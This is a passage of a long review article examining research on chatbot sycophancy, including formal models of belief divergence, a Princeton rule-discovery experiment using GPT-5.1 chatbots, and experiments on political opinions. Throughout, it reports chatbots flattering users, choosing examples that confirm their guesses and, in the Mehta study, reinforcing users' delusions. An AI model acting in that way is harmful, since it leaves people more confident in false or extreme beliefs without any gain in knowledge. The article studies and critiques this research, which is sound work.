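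They compare the result to one in economics by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which knowing a source's strategy keeps beliefs right on average but doesn't control how often they cross a threshold. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without an investigation, the judge convicts nobody. Now a prosecutor sets up an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts them all despite knowing exactly how the investigation works. The judge's average estimate of guilt is still 30%, but many more cases now reach the threshold for conviction.

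Blockchain News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* reported that a widely shared thread on X described the paper as a mathematical proof that ChatGPT induces delusional spiralling, while critics called it a stylised model. The critics are right, because the simulation involved no people or actual chatbots. It shows what follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't test whether ChatGPT or its users fit them.

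### Two users who lean opposite ways

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, start from a different worry, that flattery pushes people who disagree further apart. They built their model to explain an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together. The model shows how this could happen, but its fit with the experiment is therefore not independent evidence that the model is right.

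Two users want to estimate the same unknown quantity, θ. One starts with a higher estimate, μ_up, and the other with a lower one, μ_down, so the gap between them is Δμ = μ_up − μ_down. The chatbot has its own imperfect estimate, *s*. Its objective combines accuracy with pleasing the user, and the best compromise is to shift its answer towards the user's estimate by an amount β, the actual level of sycophancy. The user with the higher estimate is told *s* + β, and the user with the lower one is told *s* − β.

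Each user expects a shift of β̂ and subtracts it, so the first takes the chatbot's real estimate to be *s* + β − β̂, and the second takes it to be *s* − β + β̂. Each then moves a fraction *w* (between 0 and 1) of the way from their starting estimate to this corrected one. *w* is larger when users are unsure of their own estimates, and smaller when the chatbot's information is poor or its flattery is hard to predict.

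The final estimates are

user leaning up: (1 − *w*) μ_up + *w* (*s* + β − β̂)

user leaning down: (1 − *w*) μ_down + *w* (*s* − β + β̂)

When we subtract the second from the first, *s* disappears, because both users are hearing about the same estimate. The new gap is (1 − *w*) Δμ + 2*w* (β − β̂). Taking away the old gap, Δμ, gives

change in divergence = *w* [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

A negative result means that advice has brought the users closer together. This happens whenever the difference between the chatbot's flattery and the flattery they expected (β − β̂) is less than half of their original disagreement (Δμ). Advice drives them apart only if the difference is more than half.

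Suppose one person thinks a house is worth £320,000 and another thinks £280,000. The chatbot's honest estimate is £300,000, and *w* is one half. The figures below are in thousands of pounds, so the gap between the two people before any advice is 40.

| Actual flattery β | Expected flattery β̂ | What the two users hear | Final estimates | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 315 and 285 | 310 and 290 | 20 |
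| 30 | 30 | 330 and 270 | 310 and 290 | 20 |
| 15 | 0 | 315 and 285 | 317.5 and 282.5 | 35 |
| 30 | 0 | 330 and 270 | 325 and 275 | 50 |

Users who correctly predict how much the chatbot will flatter them end up equally close together whether it flatters them a little or a lot. Even users who expect no flattery move closer together when β is 15, because the chatbot still gives each of them a figure nearer the middle than their own. They move apart only when the chatbot's figures are further apart than their original estimates.

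Conlon and Schwardmann assume that users are right about β on average, though any particular chatbot may flatter more or less than they expect. The average change is then −*w*Δμ, which is always convergence. They also predict that users who underestimate flattery will converge less, which would fit their finding that people who use AI less often converged less.

The formula tracks users' estimates but not their certainty. In the house example, a chatbot with β = 20 would tell each naive user exactly what they already thought, so neither estimate would change and the gap would stay at 40. But both users would treat the chatbot's answer as new evidence, and with *w* at one half, the margin of error they attach to their estimates would shrink by about 29%. As in the Princeton study, they would become more confident without knowing more, and a measure of divergence would not show this.

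### Why both models can be right

Chandra and colleagues count how often people become extremely sure of something false, while Conlon and Schwardmann measure the average distance between two groups' beliefs. The first measure can get worse while the second improves, as happens in Chandra and colleagues' own model. In one example, naive users start out 60% sure of one answer or the other, so the two groups are 20 percentage points apart. With an inventing chatbot at π = 0.1, almost everyone believes the truth after 100 rounds and the gap nearly disappears. But the share of users who were at some point 99% sure of the false answer is several times what it is with an impartial chatbot.

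At higher rates of flattery, the groups also move apart on average. The gap between them eventually grows from 20 points to about 30 at π = 0.5, and to about 48 at π = 1. So in the simulation, as in the formula, naive users can move either together or apart, depending on how much flattery they fail to notice. Rare spirals can therefore occur even when an experiment finds convergence on average, so a few alarming cases don't show that chatbots polarise most people.

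The models differ on which chatbot is most dangerous to a user who expects some flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's formula, it is one that flatters more than the user expects. In the simulation, aware users initially expect π to be about 0.5, and the inventing chatbot is most dangerous to them when π is at or below that level. The results differ because of the length of the conversation. A user who gets a single answer can't tell that it is unusually flattering, but over 100 rounds heavy flattery becomes obvious, while occasional flattery can be mistaken for honest evidence. Selected truths are the exception because they remain hard to spot even when the chatbot flatters often.

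Both models also fix the amount of flattery in advance, so nothing users do can affect it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises, and users sometimes check the answers. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, which moves answers away from what users already believe. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by flattering them, shifting some answers towards their beliefs.

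### When the chatbot follows its own earlier messages

The simulated chatbot has no memory. It responds only to the opinion the user has just stated, so a user who changes their mind gets immediate support for the new view. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a different kind of model to real conversations and found reason to doubt that real chatbots behave this way.

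Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusional idea. In the statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so too, and this influence fades from turn to turn. The researchers estimated its strength and duration separately for the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of each on their own later messages.

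The user's influence on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started much weaker but took 0.8 turns to halve, so after about two turns it was the stronger one. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve. Delusional messages often came close together, so their effects added up, and over whole conversations the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

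If these estimates are right, the chatbot may not express doubts when the user starts to have them, because its replies partly continue what it wrote earlier. Chandra and colleagues' simulation would then understate how long a spiral can last.

The model also fitted the conversations much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it didn't. That counts against the idea that chatbots only echo delusions that would have developed in the same way without them. It doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, because something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness or a run of sleepless nights, could have affected what the user wrote next. Most of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates describe conversations that had already gone wrong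 and may not apply to ordinary ones.

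## The rule-discovery experiment and how many people found the rule

In the Princeton model, an ideal reasoner finds the truth from random examples but learns nothing, on average, from examples chosen to agree with it. Batista and Griffiths tested whether people differ in the same way when a real chatbot supplies the examples. They recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them a version of Wason's number puzzle. The median participant took 5.4 minutes and earned $1.10, or about $12 an hour.

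### The procedure

Participants saw the triple 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, they wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot responded with another triple. Every triple fitted the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people only through its choice of examples. Participants counted as finding the rule if their last guess was correct.

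The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1-Chat, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat* page describes as the GPT-5.1 model used in ChatGPT, so participants used much the same model as ordinary ChatGPT users at the time. Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI shut the model down for outside developers on 23 July 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The closest model still available is plain GPT-5.1, which OpenAI plans to retire on 1 April 2027. A new study could still reproduce the random examples, since a few lines of code can draw even numbers, but the other results would come from a different chatbot.

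### Five ways to choose the next triple

Batista and Griffiths divided the participants among five conditions. This table gives examples of triples a participant might see after guessing "even numbers going up in twos".

| Condition | What determines the next triple | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The chatbot's own habits, with no instruction to agree or disagree | 8-10-12 |
| Confirming | An instruction to support the guess | 10-12-14 |
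| Agreeable | An instruction to be agreeable | 16-18-20 |
| Disconfirming | An instruction to go against the guess | 4-10-12 |
| Random sequence | A random draw from the even numbers | 14-2-8 |

The random condition represents the unbiased chatbot in the mathematical model, and the confirming condition represents the one that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis. "Agreeable" is a looser instruction than "confirming", since a chatbot can be pleasant about a guess and still show a triple that contradicts it. The default condition is most relevant outside the laboratory because few people tell a chatbot how to choose its evidence.

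### How the task differs from Wason's

Because the chatbot supplied the triples, the Princeton participants could not test their own ideas, for example by trying 1-3-5 to see whether it got a "no". They never saw a triple that broke the rule, so they could learn that odd numbers were forbidden only by noticing that none had appeared.

The Princeton participants also had less information than Wason's students. They had three rounds, while the students who found Wason's rule on their first announcement had tried between five and nine triples and decided for themselves when they had seen enough. Nobody told the Princeton participants when a guess was wrong, although being told had helped many of Wason's students.

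The hidden rule was also of a different type. Wason told his students that his rule concerned a relation between the three numbers, whereas "even" is a property of each number by itself. Because 2-4-6 looks so much like the start of a sequence, people may never think of a rule in which the order is irrelevant. However, participants in the random condition received surprising triples that Wason's students rarely thought to try.

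### Scoring the answers

People described the rule in their own words, so Batista and Griffiths used a language model to label the answers. They counted "even numbers increasing by 2" as wrong, which is strict but fair because 14-2-8 fits the true rule but doesn't fit that answer.

The discovery rate doesn't capture partial progress, however, because the score is all or nothing. A participant who starts with "numbers going up in twos" and ends with "even numbers in increasing order" has dropped a false condition and picked up the true one, but scores the same as someone who never changed their mind.

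Batista and Griffiths labeled the answers with a different language model from the one specified in their preregistration, the plan they filed before collecting data. The switch probably changed little, because most answers are easy to label when the rule is this simple. But so few people found the rule that a handful of doubtful cases could matter.

### How many found the rule

The discovery rates cover 504 of the 557 participants. The counts in the table are worked out from the published percentages and that total.

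| Condition | Found the rule | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 28 of 95 | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | 14 of 99 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | 12 of 102 | 11.8% |
| Confirming | 9 of 107 | 8.4% |
| Default | 6 of 101 | 5.9% |

The headline claim that unbiased examples led to five times as many discoveries compares random triples with the default chatbot. Random triples did about three and a half times as well as the confirming chatbot and about twice as well as the disconfirming one. The fivefold ratio is imprecise because only six people in the default group found the rule, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. About 24 more people per 100 found the rule with random triples than with the default chatbot, with an interval from 13 to 34.

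The differences among the other four conditions are small enough to be chance. A standard test of whether those four rates differ gives a p-value of about .22, meaning that gaps at least this large would turn up about 22% of the time if the chatbot's instructions made no difference. Across those four groups, 10% of participants discovered the rule. The clearest difference in the data is between participants who saw triples drawn without regard to their guess and those who saw triples from a chatbot responding to it.

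### What the preregistered tests found

Batista and Griffiths predicted that the disconfirming chatbot would lead more people to the rule than either the confirming chatbot or the default one. The difference between the disconfirming and confirming chatbots was not statistically significant (p = .143). If the true rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, a study would need about 375 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this one had about 100 per group. The result is therefore inconclusive and isn't evidence that the two chatbots are equally good.

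The result for the second prediction was narrowly statistically significant (p = .043), and only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths had registered the one-sided test in advance. They note that the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The result would not be significant under a common correction for testing two predictions, which requires a p-value below .025.

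They also changed the statistical test from the one in their plan, but this seems to have made little difference. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives one-sided p-values of about .14 and .044 with the counts in the table, close to the published ones. How the answers were coded matters more. If one more person's answer in the default group had counted as correct, the second p-value would rise to about .075.

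The comparison between random triples and the default chatbot was exploratory, because Batista and Griffiths had not registered a prediction about it. Researchers who look through many comparisons after the fact can usually find one that seems impressive. That is unlikely to explain a gap this large, which is also in the direction the mathematics predicts. The planned comparisons were weak, and the study's strongest evidence comes from this unplanned one.

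Another exploratory test checked whether people discovered the rule at equivalent rates with the default and confirming chatbots. Batista and Griffiths counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and the likely range for the difference (from 3.4 points in the default chatbot's favour to 8.2 points in the confirming chatbot's) fell inside that margin. The margin is wide when one of the rates is only 5.9%. The paper reports the 8.2-point difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots as significant, and that difference is also smaller than 11.9 points. The test rules out a large gap between the default and confirming chatbots, but one could still lead twice as many people to the rule as the other.

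### Why random triples may have beaten deliberate disconfirmation

Only 14.1% of people who used a chatbot designed to contradict them found the rule. The difference from random triples is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about .01), though this comparison was not registered either.

One possible reason is that a chatbot's counterexample may rule out only the person's current guess. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up in twos" and the chatbot shows 4-8-12. The guess is wrong, but the numbers still rise by equal steps, so the person may switch to "even numbers with equal gaps". The chatbot then shows 4-10-12, and the person moves on to "even numbers in increasing order". By then the three rounds are nearly over.

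A random triple is likely to break several wrong rules at once. Three different numbers drawn at random are in increasing order only one time in six. A triple such as 14-2-8 rules out equal gaps, steps of two and increasing order, even if the participant has mentioned only steps of two.

Triples chosen to contradict a guess can even be misleading. In the earlier example with even numbers from 2 to 20, an agent that sees 2-4-6 and then 4-10-12 correctly drops "rising by 2". If it takes both triples for random draws, it then becomes 98.6% sure of another false rule, "ascending evens", because two ascending triples in a row would be unlikely under "any evens". A user who doesn't allow for how evidence was chosen can go wrong in much the same way as with a sycophantic chatbot, even when the evidence was chosen to oppose their belief.

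Whether this happened depends on which triples the disconfirming chatbot picked and how people revised their guesses. If the explanation is right, the chatbot's triples should mostly have been in increasing order, and many participants should have ended on "even numbers in increasing order". Another possibility is that the chatbot sometimes failed to follow its instruction. The instruction was impossible to follow when a participant had already guessed "even numbers", because no triple of even numbers contradicts that guess.

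Earlier research also suggests that telling people their rule is wrong may do little unless they can think of a better one. After Wason's students heard that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in more than half of cases. Three students later announced the same rule in different words, apparently without realising it. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, review experiments in which Michael Gorman and colleagues told people to look for cases they expected to be wrong. The advice helped in a card game with a hidden rule but not in the original 2-4-6 puzzle.

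### Why most people failed even with random triples

About 70% of the people who saw random triples did not find the rule. The ideal reasoner in the number example needed only one such triple, 14-2-8, to become certain of "any evens", but it was choosing between three rules that included the right one. A real participant has to think of "even numbers" before they can weigh it against other rules.

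People seem to find simple rules hard to think of in this puzzle. Branchini and colleagues describe an explanation by Paolo Cherubini and colleagues, in which people notice that several features of 2-4-6 occur together (the numbers are even, they increase, the gaps are equal) and treat the combination as more informative than any single feature. A rule that mentions only one feature then seems too uninformative to be the answer. People also tend to keep their first ideas. Of the 22 students whose first announcement to Wason was wrong, 18 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first triple.

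Contrast can make the right feature stand out. In a variant of the puzzle, people have to discover two rules, one for DAX triples (those in increasing order) and one for MED triples (all others). Gale and Ball, whose work Branchini and colleagues also review, gave people 2-4-6 as an example of DAX and one example of MED. About 75% solved the puzzle when the MED example was 6-4-2, which only reverses the order. About 34% solved it with 9-8-1, which differs from 2-4-6 in several ways, and only about 20% with 4-4-4.

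For the Princeton rule, the equivalent would be to show 1-3-5 and say that it does *not* fit. No participant saw an example like that. Random triples varied the order of the numbers and the gaps between them, which helped people reject wrong rules, but every number in every condition was even, so nothing drew attention to evenness.

The lack of odd examples also left "any three numbers" as a possible answer, since every triple on the screen fitted it. A participant who treated the triples as random draws could still have rejected it. If half of all numbers are even, three random numbers are all even one time in eight. After 2-4-6 and two more even triples, the examples would therefore have been 512 times as likely under "even numbers" as under "any numbers". People who only check whether a rule has been contradicted would have no reason to prefer either rule.

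The small payment and short time may also have contributed, but people can do far better with a little help. Branchini and colleagues gave Wason's original puzzle to 180 volunteers from psychology classes, split into three groups of 60. One group first learned to list the properties of the starting triple, name the opposite of each and use the opposites to make test triples. In that group, 78% found the rule within three attempts, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those with no training. The trained group tried fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, so their advantage came from trying more varied ones. They were much more likely to test a descending triple before their first attempt. A chatbot could prompt people to use opposites in the same way, and they would then be trying to disprove their own guesses.

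### The missing group without a chatbot

No group in the Princeton experiment worked without a chatbot, so we can't tell from the study whether people do worse with one than alone. Batista and Griffiths write that the default chatbot "suppressed" discovery, which is true compared with random triples but may not be true compared with no help. If about 6% of people would guess "even numbers" after seeing only 2-4-6, the default chatbot neither helped nor hurt discovery, as the mathematics predicts for agreeable examples. If 15% would guess it unaided, the chatbot made people worse at the task. The published rates are compatible with both possibilities.

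The 5.9% success rate with the default chatbot is hard to compare with results from older research. Branchini and colleagues put the usual success rate in Wason's puzzle at about 20% on the first attempt, more than three times as high. But participants in that puzzle were looking for a different rule, made up as many triples as they liked and heard whether each one fitted. By Klayman and Ha's analysis, the different rule alone is enough to make the comparison difficult.

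A new study could fill the gap with either of two comparison groups. One group could spend three rounds thinking about 2-4-6 with no further examples, to test whether the default chatbot's triples are worse than no triples. The other could make up their own triples and hear "yes" or "no", as Wason's students did, to test whether relying on a chatbot is worse than investigating for oneself. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a control group in their later experiment on decisions.

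The "five times" figure compares the default chatbot, with which 5.9% of people found the rule, to unbiased evidence, with which 29.5% did. Few people who stop using a chatbot will find a source that provides a random sample of the evidence. Many will turn to a search engine, where Leung and Urminsky found that people's own search terms can slant the results. The difference between the chatbot and what people would otherwise use could therefore be much smaller.

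## How sure participants became, and whether the ordinary chatbot acted like the confirming one

Few people found the rule with the default chatbot, but the Princeton argument also depends on them growing surer of their wrong answers. Batista and Griffiths measured confidence change as a participant's 0 to 100 rating of their own hypothesis in round three minus their rating in round one. Average confidence rose slightly, by 5.4 points, with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random triples.

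| Condition | Average confidence change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | +9.5 | 20.5 |
| Default | +5.4 | 22.7 |
| Disconfirming | −20.6 | 35.9 |
| Random sequence | −56.8 | about 41 |

The last standard deviation follows from the published test statistics. The paper shows the agreeable group's average only on a chart.

Differences between the five groups account for 36% of the variation in confidence change (η² = .36), which is a lot for a five-minute experiment. The registered predictions about confidence were much better supported than those about discovery. The confirming and disconfirming groups ended 30 points apart, or 1.04 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and the default and disconfirming groups ended 26 points apart (*d* = 0.87). The gap between the default and random groups was 62 points (*d* = 1.92), but Batista and Griffiths had not registered a prediction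 about it.

People who discover the rule have good reason to become more confident, so the paper also compares only those who missed it. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one (*d* = 1.02).

People who found the rule may even have been less confident. Confidence fell by 20.6 points across the disconfirming group but by only 15.8 among those in it who missed the rule, so it must have fallen further, by roughly 40 to 50 points, among those who found it. Perhaps they had started with a more elaborate rule and had little faith in one as simple as "even numbers". There were only 14 of them, so this is weak evidence at most.

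### Manufactured certainty, or doubt that never arose

Batista and Griffiths write that sycophantic AI manufactures "certainty where there should be doubt", but their results show a lack of doubt more clearly than an increase in certainty. Confidence rose by about 5 points in the default chatbot group and fell by about 57 in the group given random triples, so most of the 62-point difference comes from the random triples lowering people's confidence.

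The rise in confidence with the default chatbot was small by the usual standards (*d* = 0.24), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. The spread of individual changes was much larger than the average rise, so many people in that group probably became less sure.

We should partly expect a small rise, however, because people were already confident. The random group's ratings fell by an average of 56.8 points on a scale that stops at zero, so its average first rating must have been at least 56.8. Everyone gave that rating after seeing only 2-4-6, so the other groups should have started at about the same level, with at most about 43 points left to gain. The ideal reasoner in the earlier number example had even less room, and two confirming triples raised its confidence by only about 7 points. That example used three made-up rules, so its similarity to the real figures doesn't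 test the model, but it does show that the model is compatible with a rise of this size.

The results from the random condition fit the model less well. The ideal reasoner eventually becomes certain of the right rule, but most participants seem only to have lost confidence in the wrong one.

The ratings also don't track belief in a single claim, so a fall can mean that a person has learned something. Someone who gives "going up in twos" an 80 in round one and "even numbers in increasing order" a 50 in round three scores −30, even though they may now be certain that the first rule is wrong.

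Zero change in confidence may also be the wrong baseline. Without a group that worked alone, we can't tell how confidence changes when people simply think about 2-4-6 for two more rounds. If their ratings would rise by 5 points just because the guess had become familiar, the default chatbot added nothing. If their ratings would fall by 10 points as they thought of alternatives, the chatbot had a larger effect than the table suggests.

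### Who left before the end

The share of participants who didn't give a final rating differed significantly across the five groups (p = .002). It was 16.1% with random triples and 1.8% with the confirming chatbot. People may have left because they found it unpleasant to see their guesses fail.

This could distort the results if those who left differed from those who stayed, but it can't explain the large fall in confidence. The percentages imply that about 18 of 112 people in the random group gave no final rating. If none of the 18 had changed their confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. Even if all 18 had gone from 0 to 100, it would have fallen by about 32. The discovery result also holds if everyone who left without a final hypothesis is counted as a failure, which lowers the random group's rate from 29.5% to 25%.

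The small rise with the default chatbot is more fragile. If that group began with a fifth of the sample, about six ratings are missing. If those six people's ratings had each fallen by 50 points, the average rise would be 2.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude anyone who didn't finish. Instead, they used a language model to recover what it could from incomplete conversations, to reduce the differences in completion between groups. This probably explains why the paper reports 504 final hypotheses but 512 final ratings, even though participants stated their hypothesis before rating it.

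Keeping partial data was reasonable, since throwing it away would have removed more people from the random group than from the confirming one. But the paper doesn't explain how the language model decided what counted as a final rating, or report the results under the original plan. Readers therefore can't tell whether the change mattered for the small effects, though it is very unlikely to have mattered for the large ones.

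### Whether the two chatbots had the same effect

The study's most consequential claim about real products is that the default chatbot and one instructed to confirm the user's guess "behave indistinguishably", as Batista and Griffiths put it. Neither discovery nor confidence differed significantly between the two groups of participants, but that alone is weak support, because a study can miss a real difference.

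An equivalence test is the standard remedy. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant, and run two one-sided tests to see whether they can rule out a larger difference in either direction. They can if the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits entirely inside the margin.

Batista and Griffiths used an equivalence margin of 11.9 points for discovery, which is half the standard deviation in the default group and conventionally a "medium" effect. The same formula gave a margin of ±11.3 points for confidence. The two chatbots were statistically equivalent within these margins on both measures.

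The discovery margin is so wide that any rate from zero to 17.8% would count as equivalent to the default chatbot's 5.9%. This problem comes more from the method than from the particular number. The margin is half a standard deviation, and for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Half of that is larger than *p* whenever *p* is below 20%, so for any rule this hard to find, a chatbot that prevented every discovery would fall within the margin.

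Half a standard deviation is easier to defend for confidence, though still arbitrary. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example of a justified margin. On a 100-millimetre scale for lower back pain, researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because patients begin to describe themselves as "slightly better" instead of "equal" at that point. Nobody has established a similar threshold for confidence ratings of a guess about number triples. Lakens regards generic benchmarks for small, medium and large effects as a last resort.

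The paper calls the confidence bounds "pre-specified" and the test "exploratory". The formula may have been chosen in advance, but the figure 11.3 can't have been, because it depends on how much the default group's answers varied. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, argues that using half the observed standard deviation as the margin makes the test formally invalid because the hypothesis then depends on the sample, though the practical difference may be small.

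Even a margin fixed in advance can be a poor one. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes two trials of ximelagatran, a drug meant to replace warfarin for preventing strokes. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate of strokes and clots up to two percentage points higher than with warfarin, and the drug met that standard. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

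Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose replacing the pass or fail verdict with the smallest margin that the data support. For discovery, that margin is 8.2 percentage points, the far end of the published 90% interval. For confidence, it is about 9 points, based on the published averages and standard deviations, which is more than the default group's entire rise of 5.4. So the two chatbots had broadly similar effects compared with random triples, but the confirming one could still be considerably worse for people's confidence, or better for discovery.

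Testing for equivalence within a much narrower range would have needed many more people. By Lakens's figures, a study with 100 people per group has an 80% chance of showing equivalence within about 0.41 standard deviations if there is truly no difference. For the same chance of showing it within 0.2 standard deviations, or about 4.5 points of confidence here, a study would need 429 people per group.

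### Typical triples instead of tailored ones

Even if the default chatbot and the sycophantic one produced identical outcomes, that would not show that the default chatbot was choosing its triples to suit the user. Suppose it ignored the user's guess and always offered the most obvious set of three even numbers, such as 8-10-12. Most people who see 2-4-6 first guess that the numbers go up in twos, and 8-10-12 fits that guess. They would fail to find the rule and grow a little surer, just as they would with a sycophantic chatbot.

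Language models favour obvious answers when the user has expressed no opinion. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples from 96 categories, up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. In the 20 categories with comparable data from people, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies, compared with 36% of people's first responses. OpenAI's GPT models have become more conventional by this measure across releases.

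The pattern also appears with numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All 15 spread their choices less evenly afterwards.

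None of these studies asked for number triples. A favourite "random" number also isn't quite the same as a typical example, so Parikh's results are the closer parallel. Together, the studies make the rival explanation plausible but don't test it.

The explanations predict different results for people with unusual guesses. Someone might notice that 2 + 4 = 6 and guess that the third number is the sum of the other two. A chatbot that tailors its examples to the guess would offer something like 4-6-10, whereas one that gives the most obvious example would still offer 8-10-12, which would disprove the guess. Researchers could also ask the chatbot for its next triple without revealing the participant's guess, then check whether revealing it changes the answer.

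Batista and Griffiths do not analyse the triples the chatbots produced, so the paper can't show whether the default chatbot acted like the confirming one. They suggest four reasons why default chatbots might choose confirming examples, such as treating a request for help as a request for verification, but all four start from the belief the user stated. Since OpenAI has withdrawn the model, the original conversation logs are probably the best remaining evidence.

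The agreeable condition offers weak evidence that agreeableness was not what kept the default group from finding the rule. In that condition, the chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about how to choose triples. If agreeableness were the obstacle, more of it should have led fewer people to the rule. The agreeable group instead found it about twice as often as the default group, though that difference could easily be chance.

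A tendency to give obvious examples might also have weakened the disconfirming chatbot. When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers, so asking for something unusual mostly produced a different set of predictable answers. The Princeton paper's example of a triple that contradicts "increases by 2" is 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps. Counterexamples like that would let people switch to a similar rule, which may be why their confidence fell by 21 points rather than 57.

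Another possibility is that the chatbot shares the human habit of positive testing. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for this habit by having language models play the guesser in Wason's task and counting how often they try triples that contradict their own hypothesis. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses a similar game with hidden properties of words. But the Princeton chatbot ran the game and had no hypothesis of its own to test, so evidence about guessers applies to it only loosely.

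Why the chatbot said 8-10-12 matters a great deal for people with unusual beliefs, though it makes no difference to the person guessing "going up in twos". A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever each user thinks, even a delusion that nobody else shares, while a chatbot that defaults to typical examples supports common ideas and tends to contradict odd ones.

Training a chatbot to be less agreeable wouldn't stop it from favoring obvious examples, but asking it for a whole list at once might. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five sets of target proportions. About half of its answers would have had to change to match the targets when it produced them one at a time, compared with only about 3% when it wrote them as a list in one go.

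### Limits that the paper acknowledges

Batista and Griffiths think the results could change in either direction on subjects people care about more than an abstract, low-stakes puzzle. Political and social beliefs are stronger to begin with, so they may be harder for a chatbot to shift. But developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects, which could make chatbots more agreeable there than they are about even numbers. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

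The researchers also point out that matching the user is sometimes right, as when a novelist wants another gloomy chapter and has no use for a representative sample of chapters. They are concerned about the many requests that fall between pure creativity and pure fact-finding, such as asking for a second opinion or checking a social norm. Someone who asks whether a text message sounded rude usually wants to know how another person would take it, and a chatbot that repeats the user's guess doesn't answer that question.

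## Experiments on political opinions, self-image and personal conflicts

People usually have stronger views on gun control, or on who was to blame for a family quarrel, than on whether a hidden rule is "even numbers". Political and personal questions seldom have a correct answer, so experiments on them measure how extreme people's opinions are, how sure people feel and what they intend to do next, whereas the Princeton study could count discoveries of the rule.

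*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. The third comes closest to testing the Princeton explanation on real beliefs, because it separates the effect of one-sided facts from the effect of praise.

### Opinions on gun control and other political issues

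*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm the person's view in one group, and to question that view and open the person up to alternatives in another. A third group talked to the default chatbot, with no added instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

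Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made people more certain of them, while disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small, as one might expect from a few minutes' conversation about a subject on which most people had long since made up their minds. If supporters and opponents both become more extreme, they move further apart, which is the opposite of what Conlon and Schwardmann found for decisions.

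Batista and Griffiths found a small rise in confidence but had no control group to compare it with. This experiment had one, which helps with that problem. The flattered participants' opinions became more extreme than those of people who had talked about pets, so flattery did more than fail to create doubt.

People who talk about pets aren't thinking about gun control, though, so some of the rise with the flattering chatbot could have come from rehearsing an opinion for several minutes. The unprompted group is a useful check on this, since its members did discuss gun control. Their opinions did not become significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that they would. This doesn't rule out a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o makes people's political opinions more extreme without being told to flatter them.

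### Whether facts or praise changed people's minds

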